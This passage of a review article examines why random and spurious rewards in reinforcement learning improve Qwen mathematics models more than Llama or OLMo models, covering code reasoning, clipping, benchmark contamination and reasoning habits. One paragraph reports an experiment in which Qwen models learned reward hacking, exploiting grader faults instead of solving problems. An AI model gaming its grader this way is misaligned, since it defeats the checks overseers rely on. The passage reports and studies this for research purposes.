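The results also vary within the Qwen family. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, every reward except the random one produced clear improvements, so the famous finding that random rewards work applies mainly to the mathematics models. Model size also affects the results. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math, with 1.5 billion parameters, began to benefit from random rewards only after 100 steps and gained just 4.9 points on AMC, another set of competition problems.

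Qwen instruct models that Alibaba had already trained with reinforcement learning barely improved, even with true rewards. Shao and colleagues think these models had already gained most of what such training can offer. A paper that reports "no gain on Qwen" from an instruct model and one that reports a large gain from a base model may therefore both be right.

### Reasoning in code

To explain the difference, Shao and colleagues read the models' answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a short Python program while solving a mathematics problem. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote code for the distance formula, a line of output reading 10.8166…, and then the correct answer, $3\sqrt{13}$. The model could not run code, so it had predicted the output as it predicts any other text. Shao and colleagues call this habit "code reasoning".

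The next table combines their measurements on MATH-500 before training. The last column gives the change in accuracy when they made each model begin its answer with a sentence announcing that it would use Python.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Answers with code (%) | Accuracy with code (%) | Accuracy without code (%) | Change when made to use Python (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 | +15.0 |
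| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 | −19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0 | 0 | – | 3.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.8 | 0 | – | 36.8 | −21.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.8 | 0 | – | 36.8 | −28.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.0 | 0 | – | 9.0 | −1.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 21.4 | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 | −2.8 |

(For Qwen2.5-Math-7B without code, the paper gives 28.0% in its text and 35.0% in a table. Only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.)

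The two mathematics models' answers are more often correct when they contain code. Qwen2.5-7B and the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 write code just as habitually, but their answers with code are less often correct than those without it. The Llama models never write code, and they do much worse when forced to.

During training with random rewards, the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers containing code rose from 65% to 95.6%. With the other weak and spurious rewards, it reached about 90% within 15 steps. Accuracy rose too. On average across the rewards, 58.3% of the model's improvement came from problems on which it switched from plain language to code. With true rewards, code use rose sharply, then declined as the model got better at reasoning in words, which suggests that it was also learning something beyond using code.

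Qwen2.5-7B improved in the opposite way, by using code less, although both are Qwen models. Of its gain, 93.9% came from problems on which it stopped using code.

To test whether code use raises accuracy or only rises with it, Shao and colleagues first rewarded any answer that contained the word "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers and its accuracy rose, while models from other families improved little. They then combined each reward with a ban on Python. The format reward stopped working on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reward for incorrect answers worked as well as before on MATH-500 but less well on harder tests, so code use does not fully explain the gains. A reward for avoiding repetition also helped the Qwen mathematics models and almost no others.

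The instruction-tuned OLMo 2 got worse under the plain format and incorrect rewards, but it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points with the ban added. A reward that carries no information about the right answer can therefore help OLMo too, if it pushes the model away from a bad habit.

### Why clipping can favour existing habits

Qwen2.5-Math would benefit from a stronger habit of reasoning in code, but that doesn't explain why random rewards would strengthen the habit. Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening to the clipping term in GRPO.

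Under a coin flip, an answer's advantage $\hat{A}$ has nothing to do with what the answer contains, and it averages zero. Without the clip, each token's contribution to the update is $\hat{A}\,\nabla\rho$, where $\rho$ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one and $\nabla\rho$ is the change in parameters that would raise it. Because $\hat{A}$ is independent of everything else, the average contribution is zero:

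$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}\,\nabla\rho] = \mathbb{E}[\hat{A}]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\rho] = 0$$

The clip breaks this balance, because it stops the upward push on a token once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$ and the downward push once $\rho$ falls below $1-\varepsilon$. Let $\mu$ be the average upward push from answers with positive advantages:

$$\mu = P(\hat{A}>0)\;\mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \hat{A}>0]$$

The average downward push has the same size, because the two must sum to zero. Outside the band, one of them disappears and the other remains:

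$$\mathbb{E}[\text{push on a token}] = \begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

For groups of 16 answers and a fair coin, $\mu$ is about 0.48. The clip has no effect in the first of the eight updates on a batch, because the model has not yet changed and every ratio is 1. In later updates, it tends to pull back any token whose ratio earlier updates have pushed outside the band.

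The band is wide for common tokens and narrow for rare ones. Shao and colleagues give an example with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. A token with a probability of 0.85 has a band from 0.68 to 1.02, and because no probability can exceed 1, the upper limit never constrains it. A token with a probability of 0.02 has a band from 0.016 to 0.024.

Suppose both tokens are options at the same point in an answer, with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.85, the other options are also rare, and chance shifts 0.02 of probability. If the shift favours the rare token, its probability doubles to 0.04, far outside its band, so the remaining updates tend to reverse the change. If the shift favours the common token, its probability rises to 0.87 and the others fall from a total of 0.15 to 0.13. If they lose probability in proportion to what they had, each keeps 87% of it and stays inside its band, so nothing reverses the change.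 The next batch starts from 0.87, so chance gains can accumulate for the common token but are mostly lost for a rare one.

The asymmetry in this example depends on having many rare alternatives. If a single alternative held the whole 0.15, its own band would run from 0.12 to 0.18, so the common token could move equally far in either direction, between 0.82 and 0.88. The algebra therefore shows that the clip gives random rewards a non-zero average effect, but it does not by itself predict that a habit found in 65% of answers will spread to more than 90%.

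### Training without the clip

Experiments have to settle whether clipping causes the gains from random rewards, and their results conflict. Shao and colleagues disabled the clip in three ways, by removing it from the code, using the whole batch for each update, or making the batch small enough for a single update. The last two methods keep every ratio at 1, so the clip never acts. With the clip, random rewards raised accuracy by about 21 points, and the average probability of the model's chosen tokens rose. Without it, that probability stayed about level and accuracy did not improve reliably.

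The two batch-size methods make only one update for every eight in standard training, so they would probably learn less regardless of the clip. Removing the clip from the code avoids this problem, but the results then varied greatly with the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, and some runs reached high accuracy.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reached the opposite conclusion from nearly the same set-up. One member of the team worked for Alibaba's research arm in the United States. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same questions with the same learning rate, clip and group size, but a different prompt. In their runs, accuracy often improved without the clip and could decline with it. The clip affected at most 0.2% of tokens at any point in training, and about 0.1% on average.

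They also calculated that, with these settings, the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from the clip, and concluded that the correction is too small to teach the model anything. That does not quite follow, because under random rewards the ordinary part averages zero and much of it cancels over many updates, while a small correction that always pointed the same way would add up. If the ratio were 17 and the correction never changed direction, it would match the accumulated noise after roughly $17^2$, or about 290, updates. A run of 300 steps with eight updates each has 2,400 updates. The unclipped runs that improved are better evidence against the theory than this calculation.

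The two teams agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both saw at least some large gains without the clip, so the clip isn't necessary for them. Both also found that the clip makes the model more predictable. Chen and colleagues measured this as falling entropy, meaning the model concentrates its probability on fewer answers, and found that entropy rose when they removed the clip. They doubt that concentration helps by itself, since a model can just as easily become more certain of wrong answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on harder AIME problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving.

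Their own explanation is that a stronger model loses less from random rewards. For a group of $G$ answers of which $n_c$ are correct, they calculate the average "damage", meaning the credit that a true reward would have given the correct answers and a coin flip does not:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}] = \frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the damage is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. It is also 1.75 when only two are correct, so the formula alone does not separate strong models from weak ones. The damage equals all the credit that a true reward would have given. Random rewards therefore destroy all of the information for every model, but there is less to destroy for a strong model. This may explain why training a strong model with random rewards is more stable, but it does not explain the 21-point improvement.

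Shao and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026, about two months after Chen and colleagues published their objections. The first version's abstract left the exact mechanism to future work and suggested that researchers should "possibly" test their methods on diverse models. The revised abstract presented the clip as the explanation, although the evidence for it had become more contested. Shao and colleagues also dropped "possibly" and added that large gains on Qwen from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The two main gains, 21.4 and 29.1 points, are the same in both versions. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the cause as unresolved because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

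### Two published methods on other families

Because nobody would choose to train a model with random rewards, Shao and colleagues also tried two methods that other researchers had proposed for practical use. Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, has the model answer unlabelled test questions many times and rewards answers that match the majority. One-shot RL trains on a single question with a known answer. Both had worked well on Qwen.

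On Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math, both methods worked again and roughly matched training with true rewards. On the Llama and OLMo models, they often produced no gain, with a few exceptions.

These failures may partly reflect the set-up. For TTRL, Shao and colleagues kept the original settings for every model because they lacked the resources to search for better ones. For one-shot RL, they left out one component of the original method and gave every model the same training question, although the method's inventors had warned that different models may need different questions. On Qwen2.5-7B their version reached 54.8% on MATH-500, while the inventors' own trained model scored 71.2%. If changes in the set-up can lower the score by 16 points on Qwen, the family for which the method was designed, they could also hide a real gain on Llama. The experiment shows that the published recipes do not transfer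 unchanged, but researchers who retuned them for Llama might still get them to work.

Zeng and colleagues had the same problem with their ten base models, some of which needed simpler prompts or easier questions. Testing a method fairly on another model takes some adjustment like this, but it is hard to decide how much. A team that tunes a method for weeks on Qwen and for an afternoon on Llama will find that Qwen responds better.

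Families also differ in how they respond to flawed rewards. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment on reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a fault in the grader instead of solving the problem. Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it to cheat, while Qwen models of similar size did not. A safety researcher who studied only one of these families would get a misleading idea of how easily models learn to cheat.

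### Random rewards on OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and SmolLM2

Chen and colleagues claimed that random rewards also work outside Qwen, but their evidence is limited. They counted Qwen-Math, Llama and QwQ as three families, although QwQ-32B also comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. Their Llama model was one of DeepSeek's distilled versions. It started at 65.6% on MATH-500, and random rewards improved it about as much as they improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not achieve similar gains. These results are good evidence that a model's strength matters, but weaker evidence about Llama as Meta released it, which Shao and colleagues had found to get worse under random rewards.

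*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It uses models whose developers have published checkpoints, copies saved at intervals during the original training, to find when a model begins to benefit from random rewards. Most of the experiments are on OLMo 2 7B, which was scored on newly generated arithmetic word problems, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for any gain.

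Early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, 500 steps of reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing with either true or random rewards. At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, the model solved 2.5% of the problems before reinforcement learning. True rewards raised that by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards by 4.3. Five billion tokens into mid-training, the model solved 13.5% before reinforcement learning, and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

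Four of the eight runs behind that average ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four did much worse. The average change from random rewards also varied during training. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, it ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded ten points at only three of them.

So a model with no connection to Qwen can benefit from random rewards. Shao and colleagues' flat result for the finished OLMo 2 does not contradict this, since they used a later version of the model and harder problems. Because runs differ so much, a single experiment on one checkpoint could show a very large gain or none. Comparing two families under random rewards therefore requires many runs of each.

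Another of their experiments shows how much a few lucky runs can affect an average. Mao and colleagues had the model from the end of pretraining write a fixed set of answers, assigned random rewards to them, and trained two checkpoints on the same answers and rewards. Over 16 runs, the end-of-pretraining checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the early mid-training checkpoint gained 4.5. But nearly all of the 4.5 points came from one run, which went from 13.5% to 80.0%. The other fifteen gained about 0.4 points on average. The mid-training checkpoint can clearly reach scores that the earlier one cannot, but it does not do so often. When the mid-training checkpoint wrote the answers instead, it gained 13.7 points on average and the end-of-pretraining checkpoint gained 2.9.

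Random rewards can improve a model's accuracy even when the training contains no real questions. Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. A mid-training checkpoint that started at 20.5% reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, the model never rose above 23%. They report the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Because the training contained no problems, it cannot have taught the model how to solve particular ones. It seems to have made the model more likely to use abilities it already had.

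In OLMo 3 7B, large gains from random rewards appeared later in mid-training than in OLMo 2. SmolLM2 1.7B improved with true rewards at the checkpoints tested but hardly at all with random ones. Whether random rewards work therefore seems to depend on the particular model and its stage of training, which a family name indicates only roughly.

### When researchers leave weaker models out

Shao and colleagues list ten recent papers whose conclusions come from experiments centred on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They chose the same model for their own main experiments, partly because those papers had used it. New papers use the model so that others can compare their results with earlier ones, which makes later groups more likely to use it too.

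Some model choices go unreported. A group might try a new reward on Llama, see no improvement, then switch to Qwen and gain 20 points. If the paper reports only the Qwen runs, readers won't know that the method failed on Llama. The omission need not be dishonest, because the group may believe that Llama was too weak for a fair test.

Sometimes that belief is a sound reason to leave a model out. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether stronger models benefit more from random rewards, so they were right to replace ordinary Llama with the stronger distilled version. A study of how extended reasoning develops during training also needs a model that can produce it. In such cases the model's ability is part of the research question, and researchers can state it as a condition of the result.

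If a paper claims that a new reward teaches models to reason, a failure on Llama is evidence against the claim and belongs in the paper. Excluding a model as too weak also needs support, because models with low starting scores can learn. The base version of OLMo 2 started at 9.0% on MATH-500 and still improved clearly with true rewards. On easier problems, Mao and colleagues' checkpoint started at 2.5% and gained almost 80 points. A simple check is to train the same model with the true reward. If it learns from that reward but not from the proposed one, its weakness cannot explain the failure.

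The cost of testing an extra model family is modest. A run in *Spurious Rewards* took about 192 processor-hours, or roughly $400 at $2 an hour. Testing a proposed reward and a true reward on one Llama model would therefore cost about $800, plus the researcher's time to adjust the prompts and the difficulty of the questions. The variation in Mao and colleagues' results suggests that researchers should repeat each run several times, which would raise the cost to a few thousand dollars.

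The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented in 2026 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, also recommends using random or otherwise useless rewards as a standard control, which helps even when a group has the budget to test only Qwen. Suppose a new reward adds 24 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, where a correct grader adds 29.1 and rewards assigned by coin flip add 21.4. The new reward looks impressive if it is compared only with the correct grader, but it adds just 2.6 points beyond the random control, little more than the error that comes from the choice of test problems.

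## Tests of why Qwen responds differently

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why reinforcement learning does more for Qwen than for Llama. Alibaba's training data may have contained the test questions, in which case reinforcement learning only brings out memorised answers. Qwen may have picked up useful reasoning habits during pretraining, such as checking its work, that Llama lacks. Or Qwen may be better at mathematics.

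The explanations have to account for two separate facts. Qwen2.5-Math improves under random rewards, and Qwen models generally learn more than Llama models from correct rewards. Most experiments address only one of these, which explains some of the disagreement between them.

### Completing test questions from memory

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested several Qwen models for contamination, which means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. The team, mostly from Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, could not search Alibaba's data, so they looked for signs of contamination in the models' output. They gave each model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a test question and compared its continuation with the rest of the question.

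One MATH-500 problem is to count the whole numbers $n$ greater than 1 for which $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power. Given only the opening words, up to "n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the problem word for word, including $2^{24}$, and then reached the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question about the divisors of $n$.

The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a question exactly after seeing the first 60%.

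| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 273 of the 500 MATH-500 questions. It's hard to see how a model could reproduce the exact wording and numbers of so many questions without having seen them. It completed none from AIME 2025 or the May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench, both of which appeared after Alibaba released Qwen2.5. Older tests have not necessarily leaked, though. Qwen completed only one of the 272 questions in MinervaMath, which dates from 2022.

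The longest prompts are less informative because the end of a question is often easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 question, Llama completed three of the 30, although Meta had released the model before the competition. Guessing is much less likely with shorter prompts. Given the first 40% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 39.2% of MATH-500 and Llama only 0.6%.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the correct answer to the original problem. Given 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly 53.6% of the time and Llama 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%.

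The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed far fewer MATH-500 questions than the mathematics model of the same size. This suggests that the mathematics model's extra training data contained more copies of the questions, or repeated them more often. The mathematics model, which is the main model in most random-reward experiments, therefore shows the clearest signs of contamination.

The audit does not show that Qwen's mathematical ability is fake. Wu and colleagues note that Qwen2.5 also outperforms Llama on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, where they found no sign of memorisation. They report similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3 on mathematics and in Qwen2.5 on a programming test, LiveCodeBench. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the completion test and found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2 7B.

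### Random rewards on new arithmetic problems

The completion test shows that Qwen had memorised many of the questions, but it does not show that random rewards work by making the model recall the answers. To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that generates arithmetic problems no model has seen. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions that take 1 to 20 steps to solve.

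The answers are often long decimals, so a model almost never gets one exactly right, and a reward for exact answers would give it little to learn from. Wu and colleagues therefore used a graded reward. For a model's answer $a$ and the correct answer $b$, with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero, the reward is:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

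If the correct answer is 200, an answer of 200.1 earns a reward of about 0.95. An answer of 210 loses the full 0.5 for absolute error but only 0.025 for relative error, so it earns 0.475. A rough estimate of a large number can therefore earn almost half the maximum reward.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 5-step and 10-step problems, using 700 problems for training and 300 for testing each time. With the graded reward, the model improved steadily and eventually exceeded the best reward that the untrained model had obtained in 16 attempts at each problem. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. When the team reversed the reward, so that worse answers earned more, performance collapsed. Rewarding the model's most common wrong answers produced at most small gains, which faded as the problems got longer.

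Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main reason random rewards work on Qwen, and that the experiment rules out superior mathematical ability as the cause. The experiment does not rule out ability, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in more than being new. They involve long calculations instead of short competition puzzles, they use a different reward, and Qwen almost never solves the longer ones exactly. If random rewards do less harm to stronger models, as Chen and colleagues argue, such rewards should fail on RandomCalculation even if Qwen had never seen a test question.

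Wu and colleagues also show only two runs with random rewards for each setting. In Mao and colleagues' tests, only half of the runs from the OLMo 2 checkpoint that responded best made large gains. At that rate, two runs would both fail to show large gains a quarter of the time.

Those gains, on newly generated problems, are also the best evidence that contamination isn't necessary. Mao and colleagues argue that remembering an answer differs from remembering how to find one. A model that applies a familiar method to a new problem is generalising, even if its training data contained thousands of similar problems.

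A more direct test is to keep the trained Qwen model and change only the questions used to score it. Yan and colleagues did this with a model that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards. Its accuracy improved only slightly on LiveMathBench, and the gains came on the same questions whether the rewards had been correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to put its answers in the expected format. Shao and colleagues also measured only small changes on AIME 2025. Together, these results are good evidence that most of Qwen2.5-Math's gain on MATH-500 does not carry over to new competition problems, though those problems are also harder, which may explain some of the difference.

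Chen and colleagues defend their own random-reward results by saying they believe their training data is uncontaminated, because none of their datasets appear among the sources Alibaba lists for Qwen2.5-Math. But this argument covers only the questions they trained on, and the audit found memorised questions in the tests used to score models, including MATH-500.

### How Qwen2.5-Math retrieves answers

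If random rewards bring out memorised answers, there should be signs of this inside the model. Yan and colleagues, a team of eight that includes two Alibaba employees, looked for these signs. They first measured perplexity, which indicates how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicts every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 4 means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

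Researchers followed Qwen2.5-Math-7B through 150 steps of training with incorrect rewards. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell, meaning the model got better at predicting them, while the perplexity of the full text, including the questions, rose. In Llama and OLMo 2, both rose.

Yan and colleagues then tried to find where in the model retrieval happens. Several measurements pointed to layers 18 to 20 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 28 layers. To test this, they restored the original weights in part of those layers after training the model with spurious rewards. On a set of MATH-500 questions that they considered leaked, accuracy fell from 98% to 86%. The model had scored 78% before this training, so restoring those weights removed 12 of the 20 points gained. Accuracy barely changed on questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training.

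The way Yan and colleagues chose the "leaked" questions weakens the argument. They classified a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But a model that had learned something real would also go from wrong to right answers, so the definition assumes what the experiment is supposed to show. The untrained model also scored 78% on these questions, which is odd because it had supposedly failed them. Presumably it could solve most of them when asked in a different way or given another attempt.

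They treat their second main test set, MinervaMath, as contaminated because the model's score rose sharply on it, but Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of its 272 questions when given the first 60% of the text. Either the model has memorised MinervaMath in a way that the completion test misses, or spurious rewards can produce large gains on questions it has not memorised. The second possibility would count against contamination as the full explanation.

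Another experiment by Yan and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much of the model's improvement comes from memorised answers. They built a detector that estimates from a question whether the model is likely to use memorised material, and weakened the relevant neurons (individual units within a layer) when it fired. They tested this on 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had got wrong before training and right afterwards. The detector fired on 79, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. The detector never fired on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, which suggests that it picks up something specific to familiar questions. But the model still got the other 109 MATH-500 questions right. It may store memorised answers more widely than this method can reach, as Yan and colleagues suspect, or many of the gains may have another cause.

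### Reasoning habits in a number game

When problems are generated at random, memorised test answers cannot explain why Qwen learns faster. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, players given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. The game requires little mathematical knowledge but a lot of trial and error.

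The team, from Stanford University and SynthLabs, trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B in the same way for 250 steps, rewarding correct solutions. They used PPO, an older method related to GRPO. Both models started with similarly low scores. After about 30 steps, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. It finished at about 60% accuracy, while Llama reached only about 30%.

To explain the difference, Gandhi and colleagues counted four behaviours in the models' answers:

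- *Verification* means checking a result, for example by noticing that 8 × 35 is 280, which is too high.
- *Backtracking* means abandoning an approach that isn't working.
- *Subgoal setting* means breaking a problem into smaller steps.
- *Backward chaining* means working from the target back to the given numbers.

The researchers used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to count how often each behavior appeared. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B showed all four behaviors much more often than Llama 3.2 3B. It also showed them more often than Llama 3.1 70B, which has over 20 times as many parameters. The larger Llama generally used them more than the smaller one but still rarely backtracked.

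These counts show that Qwen had the habits and learned faster, but not that the habits caused the faster learning. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama the habits and repeated the training. They instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, to write solutions to 1,200 Countdown games using particular behaviours. They then fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of the solutions before starting reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen, and sometimes more.

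Two controls test whether longer answers alone could explain this. One used examples with no reasoning, and the other used examples with meaningless filler as long as the real solutions. Llama reached about 30–35% with either, roughly the same as without any examples. The examples without reasoning also made Qwen worse, because it stopped using the behaviours it had started with.

The most informative comparison used only examples in which Claude had got the answer wrong. Llama did just as well after these as after examples with correct answers. It could not have been learning solutions to the games, so it must have benefited from the way Claude searched for them.

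To make their case less dependent on Countdown examples, Gandhi and colleagues ran a final experiment with documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. They made two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the four behaviours and one with few of them. Llama improved at Countdown about as much as Qwen after further pretraining on the first set, but improved little after the second. Qwen2.5-32B had rewritten the documents in both sets as questions, reasoning and answers, so Llama's improvement after the first set cannot come merely from exposure to Qwen's writing. Still, the researchers used a Qwen model to make an American model behave more like Qwen.

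The experiments are strong evidence that habits matter when 3-billion-parameter models learn Countdown. It's less clear how far the result extends, since the team ran reinforcement learning only on models of that size and only on this game. Trying a combination, checking it and starting again is particularly useful in Countdown, and when Llama had learned all four behaviours, training strengthened backtracking and verification while the other two declined. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favour other behaviours. They also didn't test the effect of random rewards, since they rewarded correct answers throughout.

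### Extra mathematics training for Llama

In *OctoThinker*, Wang and colleagues asked a similar question about competition mathematics. When they trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, it typically put an answer in a box at the start and then repeated itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. Qwen2.5-3B's solutions grew steadily longer but stayed coherent. Qwen improved substantially on a range of tests, while Llama made small gains and got worse on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

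They suspected that the cause lay in pretraining, so in a first round of experiments they gave each version of Llama 20 billion tokens of further pretraining, called mid-training, before the same reinforcement learning. The quality of the text made a large difference. Llama improved considerably after training on MegaMath-Web-Pro, a set of mathematical web pages that a language model had cleaned up. After the same amount of FineMath-4plus, another set of mathematical web pages, it improved little and still produced endless repetition.

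Wang and colleagues next replaced a tenth of the web text with questions and worked solutions. Short solutions helped only when the team also included a small amount of instruction-following data. Long solutions, in which the writer reconsiders and corrects earlier steps, brought large gains but made reinforcement learning unstable. To keep training stable, the team had to change the prompt and raise the limit on answer length in stages. Reinforcement learning can therefore fail because of its settings even when a model is well prepared for it.

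For the final models, Wang and colleagues gave Llama 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, followed by 20 billion from one of three mixtures, which contained long solutions, short ones or both. The total is about 1.2% of the 18 trillion tokens that Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen2.5. After reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter version trained with long solutions matched Qwen2.5-3B, and the other two came close.

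This shows that something in the training data, not a fixed property of Llama's design, had been holding it back. It does not identify which part of the data matters, because the extra training taught mathematical knowledge, reasoning habits and the question-and-answer format all at once. Gandhi and colleagues brought Llama level with Qwen at Countdown with 8.3 million tokens, less than one 26,000th of the 220 billion that Wang and colleagues used. Competition mathematics requires far more knowledge than Countdown, but so large a difference also suggests that many of the 220 billion tokens may have been unnecessary for teaching reasoning habits.

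Contamination is a concern here too. Wang and colleagues found that worked solutions helped more when they resembled the test problems, and they chose their data accordingly. Some of it came from datasets derived from GSM8K and MATH, and their tests included GSM8K and MATH-500. This is normal practice if those datasets used only the training questions, but it would still prepare Llama for these particular tests. The results therefore do not show how much of the improvement would carry over to new kinds of problem.

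Long solutions made up 30% of the successful mixture, and half of those came from a dataset that, according to its name, was distilled from DeepSeek, another Chinese model. Wang and colleagues list recipes that do not learn from strong reasoning models as future work. Academics who want an American base model that responds to reinforcement learning as well as Qwen does may therefore still depend on Chinese models for training data.

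### Whether Qwen is simply better at mathematics

Qwen's higher starting scores in mathematics give reinforcement learning more correct answers to reward, but starting scores predict improvement poorly. Qwen and Llama scored about the same on Countdown before reinforcement learning and 30 points apart after it.

Wang and colleagues' final models followed the same pattern in competition mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter version trained on short solutions scored 31.4% on MATH-500, and the version trained on long solutions scored 25.8%. After reinforcement learning, the long-solution version scored slightly higher. In an earlier experiment, Llama models with 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the model with 100 billion improved more.

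Mao and colleagues found a more extreme case within a single model's training. Two OLMo 2 checkpoints each solved 3.5% of newly generated arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%, which suggests that checkpoints with the same low score can have very different amounts of usable knowledge.

"Better at mathematics" could also mean having more of this hidden knowledge, which is harder to reject as an explanation. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exceeded the best of its 16 original attempts on RandomCalculation, whose problems neither model had seen, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this points to stronger mathematical ability in Qwen. But if researchers can measure that ability only by running reinforcement learning, saying that Qwen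 learns more because it has more of it explains very little. A more useful explanation would identify what kind of training data produces the ability.

### How far the explanations exclude one another

The explanations overlap because the same document can support all of them. Suppose a web page contains a MATH problem with a worked solution in which the writer tries an approach, notices a mistake and starts again. A model that trains on the page may memorise the question and answer, learn some algebra and learn to check its work. Wu and colleagues found that some of Qwen's answers to incomplete questions contained coherent reasoning and valid Python code, which suggests that Qwen had trained on the problems alongside detailed solutions. The tendency to use code that Shao and colleagues identified could therefore have come partly from the same pages as the memorised answers.

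The evidence supports different explanations for different results. Contamination probably accounts for a good part of Qwen2.5-Math's gains from random rewards on MATH-500, but it cannot explain the Countdown results or Mao and colleagues' results on OLMo. Qwen's habits and the quality of its mathematical training data best explain why it learns more from correct rewards.

Most of the evidence also comes from small models, and usually from one size:

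| Experiment | Models given reinforcement learning | Parameters | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math, Llama 3.1 | 7–8 billion | MATH-500 and new arithmetic |
| Yan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math, Qwen3, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 | 7–8 billion, with one check at 1.5 billion | Competition mathematics |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | Countdown |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 | 1 and 3 billion, compared with Qwen at 3 billion | Competition mathematics |

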